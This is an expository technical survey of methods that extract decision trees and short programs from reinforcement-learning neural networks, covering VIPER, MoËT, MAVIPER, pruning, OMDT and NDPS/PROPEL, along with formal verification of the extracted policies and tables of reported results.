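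The difference V(s) − Q(s, a) is the expected return lost by choosing a in state s. Bastani and colleagues prove that the teacher's expected return minus the student's equals the expected sum of these losses over the steps of the student's run. If the student chooses the first few actions of a run and the teacher chooses the rest, handing one more action to the student lowers the expected return by the expected loss from that action. After T such changes, where T is the number of steps in the run, the student chooses every action, so the losses add up to the full difference in return.

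A small example from the VIPER paper shows that a tree can disagree with the teacher more often yet lose less reward. With specific numbers filled in, a player starts at position 0 in a row that runs from −9 to 9 and has 30 steps. At position −8, the player can go down to a prize of 30. Position 9 holds a prize of 29.5. Moving left from −9 ends the run with nothing. The teacher walks left to −8, goes down and collects 30.

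We can compare two students that are single-leaf trees, one that always moves left and one that always moves right.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Positions visited | 0 to −9 | 0 to 9 |
| Actions that match the teacher's | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Total cost, the sum of V − Q | 30 | 0.5 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |

"Always left" matches the teacher until −8, where its one mistake, walking past the prize, loses 30 points. "Always right" goes the wrong way nine times, but the first eight moves lose nothing because the teacher would still have time to walk back and collect the 30 points. Only the last move, from 8 to 9, loses half a point. Anyone choosing between the two by fidelity would pick "always left", which earns nothing.

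### The VIPER loop

VIPER is DAGGER with weights, and its student is always a decision tree:

1. Run the current policy several times. In the first round this is the teacher, and later it is the latest tree.
2. Label each visited state with the teacher's action, and add it to the dataset.
3. Draw a training sample from the dataset, choosing each state with probability proportional to w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over all actions a.
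4. Fit a tree to the sample with CART, the standard greedy program.
5. Go back to step 1. After a set number of rounds, return the tree that performed best in validation.

The weight w(s) is the expected return lost by taking the worst action in state s instead of the best. Suppose the pole is nearly upright, and the expected return is 200 after the right push and 199 after the wrong one. The weight is then 1. If the pole leans so far that the two returns are 150 and 10, the weight is 140, so a visit to this state is 140 times as likely to enter the sample as a visit to the first. Bastani and colleagues call states with a large weight critical. On average, sampling this way has the same effect as penalising errors in proportion to w(s), and it works with unmodified CART.

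For teachers that output only a probability for each action and no Q, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability instead. A state where the teacher gives the two actions probabilities of 99% and 1% gets a weight of log(0.99) − log(0.01) = 4.6, while a 60–40 split gets 0.4. This is a rough substitute, since a network can assign a high probability to an action even when the choice matters little.

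Weighting errors by their consequences is older than VIPER. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) describes a variant of DAGGER called AGGREVATE, in which the expert takes over partway through a run so that the learner can observe how bad an action's consequences are. VIPER estimates this from the teacher's Q-function instead.

The weights are a cruder measure than the costs in the last section. VIPER draws the sample before the tree exists, so it bases each weight on the worst possible action, not the one the tree will choose. In the example with the row of positions, Bastani and colleagues specify that an unavailable action ends the run, so trying to go down anywhere except −8 forfeits everything. The worst action therefore costs 30 at every position from −8 to 8, all these positions get the same weight, and VIPER would choose "always left" after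 all. If "down" were an option only at −8, the weight would be 30 there, 0.5 at position 8 and zero everywhere else, and "always right" would win. The example therefore supports counting costs more strongly than it supports VIPER's particular weights.

The theory also doesn't cover decision trees. Bastani and colleagues prove that a version of DAGGER with these weights loses at most T times its average weighted error, plus a small term. The factor u no longer appears in the formula, although it returns through the weights if the student errs in critical states. But the proof requires a convex training loss, one with no false minima where training can get stuck, and decision trees don't have one. The case for VIPER therefore depends on its experimental results.

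### Scores and sizes

Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for four tasks. In Atari Pong, the return is points won minus points lost over 21 rounds. Toy Pong is a simplified game in which a wall replaces the opponent and the player earns a point for every step the ball stays in play. In cart-pole, the controller has to keep the pole up while the cart moves to the right. Half-cheetah is a simulated running robot.

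| Task | Highest possible return | Network | Tree | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 769 |
| Toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah | no fixed limit | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

On the first three tasks, the trees performed as well as the networks. The toy Pong tree replaces a network of 600 neurons, and the cart-pole tree is a single test that chooses between two actions. Half-cheetah, the task that requires the tree to output continuous forces, needed by far the largest tree, which still scored 4% lower than the network.

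The table has no column for fidelity because Bastani and colleagues report only returns, which suits their purpose of running the tree in the network's place. Some of the trees, such as those with 769 and 9,757 nodes, are too large for a person to follow, but a computer can check them.

To find out whether the weights help, Bastani and colleagues also ran plain DAGGER on Atari Pong with trees of depth 4 to 16, and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score:

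| Score in Atari Pong | VIPER | DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

VIPER's trees are 4 to 27 times smaller. Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER prioritizes accuracy in critical states. In Pong, the paddle's position hardly matters while the ball is moving away, so a tree that copies the network's every movement wastes most of its nodes. Even with the weights, gaining the last point, from 20 to 21, takes six times as many nodes.

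They also compared VIPER with fitted Q iteration, a direct training method that retrains a decision tree at every step and has no finished teacher to copy. On cart-pole, fitted Q iteration reached an average return of only 104.3 after 200,000 runs, while VIPER reached 200 with far fewer, even counting the runs that trained the network. This is weak evidence for extraction, because a tree with one test is enough for the full score. Building such a tree only requires choosing one of four measurements, a cut-off and two actions. A direct search through trees that small ought to succeed, so the low score points to a weakness in fitted Q iteration rather than in direct training in general. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees aren't the smallest possible. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to several agents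 that act together.

### Measuring robustness

Bastani and colleagues first checked robustness. A policy is robust up to a distance d in a given state if changing every measurement by up to d can't change the action. The largest such d is easy to compute for a tree, because each leaf covers a box of states. The program computes the distance from the current state to every leaf with a different action and takes the smallest. Suppose the ball is at 10, the paddle is at 5, and the tree's action is "up". The nearest leaf with a different action covers states with the ball beyond 12 and the paddle below 4. To reach it, the ball measurement has to change by 2 and the paddle measurement by 1, so the distance is 2, the larger of the two.

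For the 769-node Pong tree, this took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Bastani and colleagues checked a neural network in the same states with Reluplex, a solver for linear constraints that also handles ReLU units. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced the solver, tested it on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and reported that it could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. On the Pong network, the solver took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Its distances were accurate only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

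The tree was therefore about 4 times faster to check in the easiest state and more than 1,200 times faster in the hardest. Checking time also depends on the tree's size, since the 7,967-node DAGGER tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

Bastani and colleagues trained the network in this comparison separately from the tree's teacher, so that Reluplex had something comparable to the tree to check. The teacher plays from the pixels on the screen, while the tree and the second network get a handful of numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball and the paddle. The tree therefore replaces the part of the teacher that decides how to move, but not the part that finds the ball in the picture. Playing from the screen would require another program to extract the coordinates, and no proof about the tree covers that program's errors. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical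 systems, and point out that most proofs need a model of the task in terms of such numbers anyway.

### A fault behind a perfect score

A robust policy can still choose bad actions. Proving that a policy never loses requires exact rules for how the game responds to each action. Bastani and colleagues had these rules for toy Pong, because they wrote the game, but not for Atari Pong.

They set out to prove that if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns to the upper half within 40 steps. (The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit up or down per step, so 40 steps are enough for a round trip.) This covers games of any length, because the same claim applies again each time the ball comes back. The proof works as follows:

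1. Split the possible states into regions in which the tree always chooses the same action and the ball moves in a straight line or bounces in the same way. Within each region, the next state is a linear function of the current one.
2. Write these linear rules out 40 times, once for each step.
3. Add the condition that the ball starts in the upper half and never returns to it.
4. Give all the constraints to Z3, a general-purpose solver. If it finds a solution, the solution is a game that the tree loses. If it proves that there is none, the tree can't lose.

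Z3 found that the paddle can swing back and forth and miss the ball when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. Ordinary testing had not revealed this, since the tree had a perfect average score over its test games. Bastani and colleagues report that the network did not have this fault, so the copying introduced it. They add that they cannot know whether the network has other faults.

They then repaired the system by hand in two alternative ways. The first added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in the region where the tree went wrong. The second lengthened the paddle by one unit, which changes the game rather than the tree. Z3 proved that no losing game remained after either repair, and each check took less than five seconds.

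Repairs like the first are an advantage of trees. Someone can trace a losing game to the leaf responsible, override only that leaf, and use a second proof to check whether the repair broke anything else. Repairing a network would require retraining it, which might not fix the problem.

### What ten steps of cart-pole leave out

The cart-pole proof is much weaker. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, give an example tree for this task that pushes left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and pushes right otherwise. The tree is simple, but the equations for the pole's motion contain sines, cosines and products, which Z3's linear constraints can't express.

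Bastani and colleagues therefore replaced the equations with a linear approximation that is accurate when the pole is nearly upright. They proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps from any start close to the centre, and the proof took 1.5 seconds. In Schilling and colleagues' version of the task, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so ten steps last 0.2 seconds.

Schilling and colleagues show why nobody simply proves the property for all time. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a system controlled by a decision tree is safe, even if the system follows the simplest kind of dynamics. The question becomes decidable when the number of steps is limited, but it is still very hard in the worst case. They also note that checking a continuous system only at fixed moments weakens the guarantee, since the system could become unsafe between checks.

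Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove that a tree is stable, which means that the cart and pole settle at the target position instead of the pole merely staying up. Neither the extracted tree nor its network was stable, because the reward did not require it. They got a stable tree by imitating a controller from classical control theory, which calculates its actions from a model of the system, instead of a neural network. The new tree has three nodes, with a linear formula at each leaf. They proved in 3.9 seconds that it is stable when all four measurements start within 0.03 of the target, again for an approximation of the true equations.

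König, Marton and colleagues show in *VESPA* (2026) how much a ten-step proof can miss. They extracted 21 new cart-pole trees with VIPER and picked three with returns of at least 490 out of 500. They then checked whether each tree keeps the pole up and the cart within its track. They started with a box containing every possible starting state and cut it wherever the tree's action changes, then moved each piece forward one step and cut again. The computed pieces are slightly too large, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

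All three trees passed for ten steps, but none passed for 200. König and colleagues confirmed two of the failures by finding runs in which those trees broke the safety condition before step 200. One tree did so from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start.

They also automate the kind of repair that Bastani and colleagues did by hand. Their program traces each possible failure back to earlier states and continues training the tree from there. They applied it to trees trained directly on the task rather than to trees from VIPER. On cart-pole, the average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average return fell from 496 to 423. On a version of the mountain-car task, the return rose slightly, and 53 of 60 attempts produced a proof that the car reaches its goal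 within 200 steps from every possible start.

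## How much reward later policy trees lose, and whether direct training does better

Bastani and colleagues reported their trees' returns but not their fidelity, which is how often a tree matches its teacher. Some later studies report both, and in those studies the trees with higher fidelity often don't collect more reward.

### High fidelity and poor play

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, copied networks that play two Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, one copy was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. It chose the network's action in 82.9% of states but still played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree chose the network's action in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher than the network.

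The Ms. Pac-Man student learned from only 36 examples and the Road Runner tree from 153. The network's vision layers reduce the screen to 16 numbers, and the method estimates how much each number contributed to the teacher's choice in states from 1,000 recorded games. It groups these contributions into as many clusters as the game has actions and finds one state roughly midway between each pair of clusters. Each of these states, labeled with the teacher's action, is one training example. Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions, which make 36 pairs, and Road Runner has 18, which make 153.

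As in the VIPER example with the row of positions, fidelity measures only how often a student's actions match its teacher's, while the lost return depends on V − Q, the return lost by taking each action. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps. A student with 82.9% fidelity departs from its teacher 171 times, and if each departure loses one point, it finishes 171 points behind. A student with 54.7% fidelity departs 453 times, but if 440 of those departures make no difference and the other 13 gain two points each, it finishes 26 points ahead.

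In Road Runner, some of the tree's departures from the teacher's actions are probably harmless. The game's 18 actions are all the combinations of a joystick position and the fire button, and several of them may move the runner in much the same way. A departure can improve on the teacher only if the teacher is imperfect, because V − Q is negative only where the tree's action is better than the teacher's. Because the tree's lead was slight, chance may also have contributed to it.

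*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) trained students on all the states that the teachers visited in 1,000 runs. The Road Runner tree for the same type of teacher collected 98.9% of the teacher's return, so this time the tree did not beat its teacher. In Lunar Lander, where the controller fires engines to land a spacecraft, higher fidelity again did not mean higher return. With one teacher, the tree had a fidelity of 78.0% and collected 45.6% of the return, while a logistic regression had a fidelity of 73.0% and collected 198.4%. That teacher must have been poor, since a logistic regression nearly doubled its return. With a stronger teacher, the logistic regression collected 99.1% of the return and the tree 81.8%.

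The worst students computed a single weighted sum and rounded it to an action number. In Lunar Lander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the teacher fires the left engine in half of a group of similar states and the right engine in the other half, the average is 2, so the student fires the main engine, which the teacher never did in those states. With the poor teacher, this student's return was −1,471% of the teacher's.

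A fidelity of 100% can be uninformative too. One of the teachers took the same action at every step in both Atari games, so a tree with a single leaf copied it perfectly.

### Small trees behind a weighted sum

On harder tasks, trees grow large partly because each test uses only one feature. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a square grid with exits on the left and right, where the best policy is to go left below the diagonal and right above it. An ordinary tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase of horizontal and vertical cuts, and VIPER's tree needs 9 nodes for a 5 × 5 grid and 21 for a 10 × 10 grid. A tree with a single test of a weighted sum, roughly "is x + y above 4?" on the smaller grid, needs 3 nodes at any grid size.

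MoËT combines several small trees, called experts, with a gate that uses weighted sums of the features to decide how much each expert counts. It takes CART's place in the VIPER loop and trains as follows:

1. For each state, calculate each expert's responsibility. This is the gate's probability for the expert times the probability that the expert gives to the teacher's action, divided by the total for all experts.
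2. Refit each expert, weighting the states by its responsibility for them.
3. Adjust the gate slightly so that it favours the responsible experts, and repeat.

Suppose the gate gives two experts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the experts assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the teacher's action. The products are 0.54 and 0.12, so the first expert has 82% of the responsibility and the second has 18%. The state then mostly affects the training of the first expert, which already handles it better.

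In one version, only the expert that the gate rates highest chooses the action. The choice then follows a single path through one small tree, and Z3 can check the whole model. Vasic and colleagues report higher rewards and fewer disagreements with the teacher than for VIPER's trees on five tasks, including cart-pole, Pong and Lunar Lander. However, the low node counts make the method look simpler than it is, as they do whenever a test is a weighted sum.

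### Several agents at once

Copying a team is harder than copying one player, because a tree can also fail when its teammates make mistakes. In one task that Milani and colleagues use, two defenders protect two targets from an adversary who doesn't know which target is real. The defenders succeed only if they cover both. Suppose the teacher networks send one defender left and the other right. If the second defender's small tree wrongly sends it left in some states, the team fails in those states even if the first defender's tree copies its own teacher perfectly.

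Applying VIPER to each agent separately doesn't prepare the trees to work together, because each tree trains alongside teammates that the networks still control. MAVIPER collects states by running all the trees together, then grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a level to a tree, it predicts what all the finished trees would do in each training state. It drops the states in which too few of them would act correctly, because one agent's correct action helps little there if its teammates act wrongly. The tree can then use its few nodes on states where the team can succeed.

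Milani and colleagues tested trees with a maximum depth of 6 on three tasks, with ten training runs per method and 100 test runs for each result. They judged the trees by task performance because they intend the trees to replace the networks. The separate and joint versions both generally outperformed plain imitation and fitted Q iteration, and the joint version coordinated better.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) uses much larger trees. The teacher networks control five simulated drones on a 20 × 20 grid. The drones must find and capture three targets within 200 steps, and they send each other messages from a vocabulary of 128 codes. For each drone, Farooq and Iqbal fitted a CART tree to 100,000 states and actions from 1,000 runs.

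Increasing the depth from 15 to 20 raised each tree's fidelity on new states only from 97.9% to 98.3%, while its size grew from about 1,800 to about 4,200 inner nodes. The choice of features mattered far more. With the raw observations, fidelity at depth 15 was only 78.2%, and the increase to 97.9% came from 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of neighbours in radio range.

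A fidelity of 97.9% still means about four disagreements per drone in a run of 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case limit on how far the network's risk of an accident can exceed the tree's, which is the number of steps times the disagreement rate. Here that limit is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. In practice the collision risks were close, at 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks. Where the trees disagreed with the networks mattered more than how often, since only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, while 68% occurred in crowded areas with several drones in radio range.

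The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety, but these results aren't proofs like the one for toy Pong. A model with all five drones would be too large to check, so the program checks two drones at a time, uses statistics from recorded runs to represent the others, and adds up the collision risks of the ten pairs.

The paper doesn't report return, and its figures for task success are inconsistent. The trees captured every target with a probability of 43.8%, compared with 48.2% for the networks, but elsewhere the paper gives the networks' success rate as 73.8%. It also says that a requirement to capture at least three targets with a probability of 70% or more was met. There are only three targets, so this is the same event that was given a probability of 43.8%. It is therefore unclear how much the conversion reduced task performance.

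### Continuous control

A tree that outputs a force can produce only as many different forces as it has leaves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a student seminar project, shows how this limits a pole-balancing controller. The teacher network can apply any force between −3 and 3, but the tree has a maximum depth of 7, so it has at most 128 leaves and can output at most 128 different forces.

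To keep the tree small, they added a feature of the form

urgency = angle + K × angular velocity,

where K is a constant. A pole that leans right but is already swinging back needs less of a push than one that is still falling, and the added feature captures this in one test. They also added random noise to the teacher's actions while recording, so that the data would show how the teacher recovers from trouble. This is a simpler remedy than DAGGER's for the lack of recovery examples, but the states still come from the disturbed teacher, not from the tree.

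The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs, so it got the same return as the teacher network. But it switched rapidly between pushing left and right, while the network made small, smooth corrections. Such switching could wear out a real motor, but it doesn't lower the reward, which is one point for every step the pole stays up. Al-Tamari and Kadour show fidelity only in a plot. One of their numbers must also be wrong, because they say the pole swings by about 0.5 radians although a run ends at 0.209.

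In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves for ten tasks of varying difficulty. Balancing a pole, for example, is much easier than controlling a simulated runner. The table shows average returns for six of the tasks.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander, separate engine commands | 149 | 233 |
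| Lunar Lander, continuous thrust | 262 | 236 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker (two-legged) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees lost 44% of the return on half-cheetah and 54% on the walker, probably because their number of leaves was limited. Bastani and colleagues' tree lost only 4% on half-cheetah, but it had 9,757 nodes, and the network it was extracted from scored less than half as much as the network used for these trees. Trees may lose more when the original network scores higher.

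### Pruning by return

A tree with 1,024 leaves is too large to read. Ringer and Tokic therefore remove nodes one batch at a time and run the tree after each removal to check that it still does the task:

1. Run the tree and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree. If its average return is below the required minimum, undo the removal, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
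4. Merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action, then start again. Stop when no removal passes.

Visit counts alone would be risky, because a rarely visited node may hold the action that prevents a crash. The required minimum depends on the return R of the last accepted tree:

minimum = min(max(R − Δ, Φ), Γ).

Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, Φ is a floor, and Γ is the original tree's return minus Δ. Suppose the original tree scores 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160. If the last tree scored 185, the next must score at least 175. If the last tree scored 165, the next must score at least 160, the floor. If pruning raised the score to 210, the next tree must score at least Γ, which is 190, rather than 200, so one lucky result doesn't block all further pruning.

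Ringer and Tokic call this a non-inferiority test, which in statistics must show with a stated confidence that the loss is smaller than some margin. Their test compares two averages and ignores how much each could vary by chance. In Lunar Lander with continuous thrust, trees with 31, 32 and 126 leaves scored 168.2, 206.4 and 163.5. The standard deviations between runs were 91 to 157 points, so some of these differences may be noise. The 32-leaf tree kept 78% of the network's return, but a tree chosen for the best of many noisy scores will probably do somewhat worse in a new test.

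### The best tree of a given size

When a small tree loses reward, either no tree of that size can do the task well or the algorithm failed to find one that can. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* presents a method called OMDT that can distinguish these cases on small tasks. It requires a complete description of the task, with every state, the reward for every action and the probability of every outcome, but no teacher.

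The main unknowns are the numbers x(s, a), which measure how often the policy takes action a in state s. Later steps count for less, by a factor γ per step. OMDT maximizes the total reward,

Σ x(s, a) × R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s. The frequencies must also be consistent, so for every state s,

Σ x(s, a) = p(s) + γ × Σ P(s′, a, s) × x(s′, a).

The left side adds up the visits to s over all actions. On the right, p(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum counts arrivals from every state s′ by every action. These equations alone describe any policy. To restrict them to trees of a fixed depth, OMDT adds four requirements:

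- Each inner node compares one feature with one cut-off.
- Each state follows the tests down to one leaf.
- Each leaf holds one action.
- x(s, a) is zero unless the leaf that s reaches holds action a.

All of these can be written with linear formulas and yes-or-no variables, which general-purpose solvers can handle. The solver keeps track of the best tree found so far and an upper limit on what any tree of the allowed size could score. When the best tree's score reaches that limit, the tree is provably optimal for that size.

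The comparison with VIPER used 13 tasks, trees of depth 3 and a two-hour time limit. VIPER learned from the best possible policy with exact Q values, so VIPER's losses don't come from a poor teacher. The table scales returns so that random actions score 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1.

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT | OMDT tree proved optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
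| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Repairing a computer network | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

Over all 13 tasks, OMDT scored higher on eight, tied on three and scored lower on two. On eight tasks, its trees used at most seven tests and came close to the best policy of any size. A tree that copies the best policy exactly can be much larger. In a navigation task, the exact copy had 68 tests, while OMDT's tree did equally well with seven.

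In Frozen Lake, the player must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. On the largest grid, the teacher often passed through the right-hand side, and VIPER's tree used some of its eight leaves to copy the teacher's moves there. But the tree's own policy never reached that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. VIPER also trains on states the tree visits, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because the teacher's states from the first round stay in the dataset. More fundamentally, the best small policy may take a different route from the best large one, and a method that copies the large policy's actions doesn't search for that route.

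VIPER fails on XOR for a different reason. The best policy fits in a small tree, so imitation could succeed in principle, but VIPER relies on CART, a greedy tree learner, and greedy learners handle XOR poorly. A better tree learner might fix this while still imitating the teacher.

The running time of OMDT's solver can grow exponentially with the size of the task. On tic-tac-toe, OMDT still did worse after two hours than VIPER, which finished in 21 seconds. OMDT also needs a list of every state and probability, while VIPER needs only a simulator. Nobody can list the states of a task with continuous measurements or images.

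### Learning the tree by trial and error

Other direct methods learn from a simulator. Topin and colleagues (2021), cited in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, change the task so that any solution amounts to a decision tree. In a pole-balancing version, the controller would start each decision with only the range of possible pole angles, −12 to 12 degrees. It could then test whether the angle is above 0, for a small reward penalty, or push the cart immediately. Each test would narrow the range, which would return to −12 to 12 degrees after a push.

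A network can learn this modified task by ordinary reinforcement learning. Because it chooses from the ranges alone, its choices already form a tree. It starts with the widest ranges and asks a first question, and each answer leads to another question or to an action. Following every possible answer produces the whole tree without losing anything in the conversion. Training is the difficult part, because the network has to learn which questions to ask as well as what to do, without seeing the full state.

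Gradient methods adjust the tree's own tests and leaves. One such method trains a soft tree, like Frosst and Hinton's, to collect reward, then replaces its probabilities with hard yes-or-no tests. This replacement changes the policy after training. Suppose a soft node splits 55 to 45 between two leaves that push in opposite directions, so that the pushes nearly cancel out over time. The hard version pushes the same way every time. In the OMDT experiments, trees hardened this way did no better than random actions.

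SYMPOL and DTPO, both from 2024, avoid that final conversion. SYMPOL uses hard tests whenever the tree acts and treats them as smooth only when calculating how to adjust them. DTPO works out how the action probabilities in the visited states should change to raise the return, then fits a new tree to the changed probabilities with a standard tree learner. Al-Tamari and Kadour cite DTPO as evidence that directly trained trees can match neural networks.

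Methods that train trees directly must find a good policy while searching for a tree that can express it, whereas VIPER starts with a policy that already solves the task. This isn't necessarily a disadvantage on an easy task. Before any repairs, the cart-pole trees that König and colleagues trained directly scored about as well as the best ones they extracted with VIPER.

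## Programs that imitate a driving policy

Unlike a tree with one fixed action per leaf, a program can compute its action with a formula, and it can use past readings as well as the current one. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) extracted such programs from a network that drives a car in TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator). They used a practice mode that leaves out race strategy such as pit stops. At each step, the driver gets readings from 29 sensors and sets acceleration and steering.

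### The policy language

The basic part of every program is a PID controller, a standard feedback formula that pushes one measurement towards a target. Its output is

c1 × P + c2 × I + c3 × D,

where c1, c2 and c3 are constants and

- P is the target minus the latest reading,
- I is the sum of "target minus reading" over the last five readings,
- D is the second-latest reading minus the latest.

P corrects the present error, I grows if the error persists, and D resists sudden changes.

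A program is either one PID controller or an "if" that chooses between two smaller programs. Each condition checks whether a weighted sum of sensor readings is above zero, or combines several such checks with "and" or "or". The programs in the experiments could have up to five nested ifs.

Verma and colleagues call this restricted grammar a *sketch*. It contains a lot of human knowledge, because someone has decided that good driving means switching between PID controllers. When they removed the sketch and searched the full language for twelve hours, they found no program that could finish a lap. But a restricted language can exclude the best policy. *DiPRL* (2026), which learns programs with if-else branches but no loops, notes that the result may be readable but suboptimal if a task needs a loop.

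### How the search works

The method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), starts from a trained network and works as follows:

1. Let the network drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. List program templates, which are programs with blanks for the constants, starting with the short ones. Fill in the blanks so that each program imitates the network, drive with the best imitators, and keep the one that earns the most reward.
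3. Drive a lap with the current program. Look up what the network would do at each point, and add the answers to the records.
4. List neighbouring templates by removing parts of the current program and regrowing them according to the sketch.
5. Tune the constants of each neighbour to minimize the total gap between its actions and the network's over all the records.
6. Drive with the closest neighbour. If it earns more reward than the last program, go back to step 3. Otherwise return the last program.

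Step 3 counters drift in the same way as DAGGER and VIPER. Without it, no program finished a lap on either training track. Step 5 uses Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the results so far to choose which constants to try next.

The network makes the search easier because it gives a target for every action, while the reward depends on the whole lap and can change erratically when the program changes slightly. Without a network to imitate, the search found a program that took 127 seconds to lap the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, compared with 62 seconds for NDPS. On the harder track, Aalborg, it found no program that could finish.

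That is evidence against one way of searching directly, and newer methods can use more tools. *Code to Control* (2026) describes learning policies in ordinary Python, rather than a special language, through interaction with Atari games and continuous-control tasks. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) uses a language model to propose the program and a numerical optimizer to tune the constants, which language models often guess poorly. NDPS also handles templates and constants separately.

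### One program in words

This is the acceleration program that NDPS found on Aalborg, with the notation simplified:

```
if TrackPos is between -0.001 and 0.001
then 3.97*(0.44 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.44 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
else 3.97*(0.40 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.40 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's distance from the centre line and RPM is the engine speed, both on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The program sets a target engine speed of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. It accelerates if the engine is too slow and eases off if it is too fast, but resists any sudden change.

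The third term matters most from moment to moment. Suppose the car is in the middle of the track and the engine speed has held steady at 0.42. The first two terms add up to about 0.08, so the car accelerates gently. If the engine speed had risen by 0.01 since the previous reading, the third term would subtract 0.49, about six times the sum of the other two.

The steering program is a single PID controller, with no "if" statements, that steers the car back towards the centre line. The two programs together use only two of the 29 sensors, and neither measures the road ahead. The car therefore can't brake before a bend. It can only react once it has drifted off the line, so it has to drive the whole track at a speed that is safe for the bends.

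### What the program lost and gained

| | Track | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time | CG-Speedway-1 | 54 s | 62 s |
| | Aalborg | 110 s | 159 s |
| Standard deviation of steering | CG-Speedway-1 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| | Aalborg | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Distance before crashing, with two unreliable sensors | CG-Speedway-1 | 21 m | 1,976 m |
| | Aalborg | 71 m | 1,477 m |

The program is 13% slower than the network on the easy track and 45% slower on the hard one. Verma and colleagues don't report how closely the program's actions match the network's, but its steering varies so much less that it can't be a close copy.

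In the sensor test, the engine-speed and track-position sensors each failed to give a reading half the time. The program drove at least 20 times as far as the network, although the test should have favoured the network because these are the two sensors the program depends on.

The program and the network differed most on four tracks that neither had trained on. The program finished all four, and the network crashed on all four. On one of them, Ruudskogen, the network drove an average of 3,232 metres before crashing, just short of a full lap of 3,274.

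Verma and colleagues also proved that if the engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total over six readings, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They considered the network too large to verify with the tools of the time.

NDPS did worse on three simpler control tasks. On cart-pole, its best program scored 183 out of 200, below the 195 that counts as solving the task, while the network scored 198. Bastani and colleagues mention this weakness, and their three-node tree scored the full 200 on a similar task. The NDPS policy language can express a single test like the one in that tree, so the low score probably came from the search rather than the language.

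### PROPEL: improving the teacher and the program in turn

NDPS copies a fixed network, so it can't do much if the network drives badly or in a way that no short program can reproduce. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, address both problems with a method called PROPEL. It starts from a program and repeats two steps:

1. *Update.* Add a small neural correction to the program, so that the action in state s is program(s) + λ × network(s), where λ is a small constant. Keep the program fixed and train the network by reinforcement learning to earn more reward.
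2. *Project.* Treat the corrected driver as the teacher, and extract a new program from it by imitation, with the same kind of repeated labelling as before.

If the program steers by 0.10 in a bend and the trained correction adds 0.03, the next program learns to steer by about 0.13 there. The teacher that each program imitates is the previous program plus a small change, so it stays close to what a program can express.

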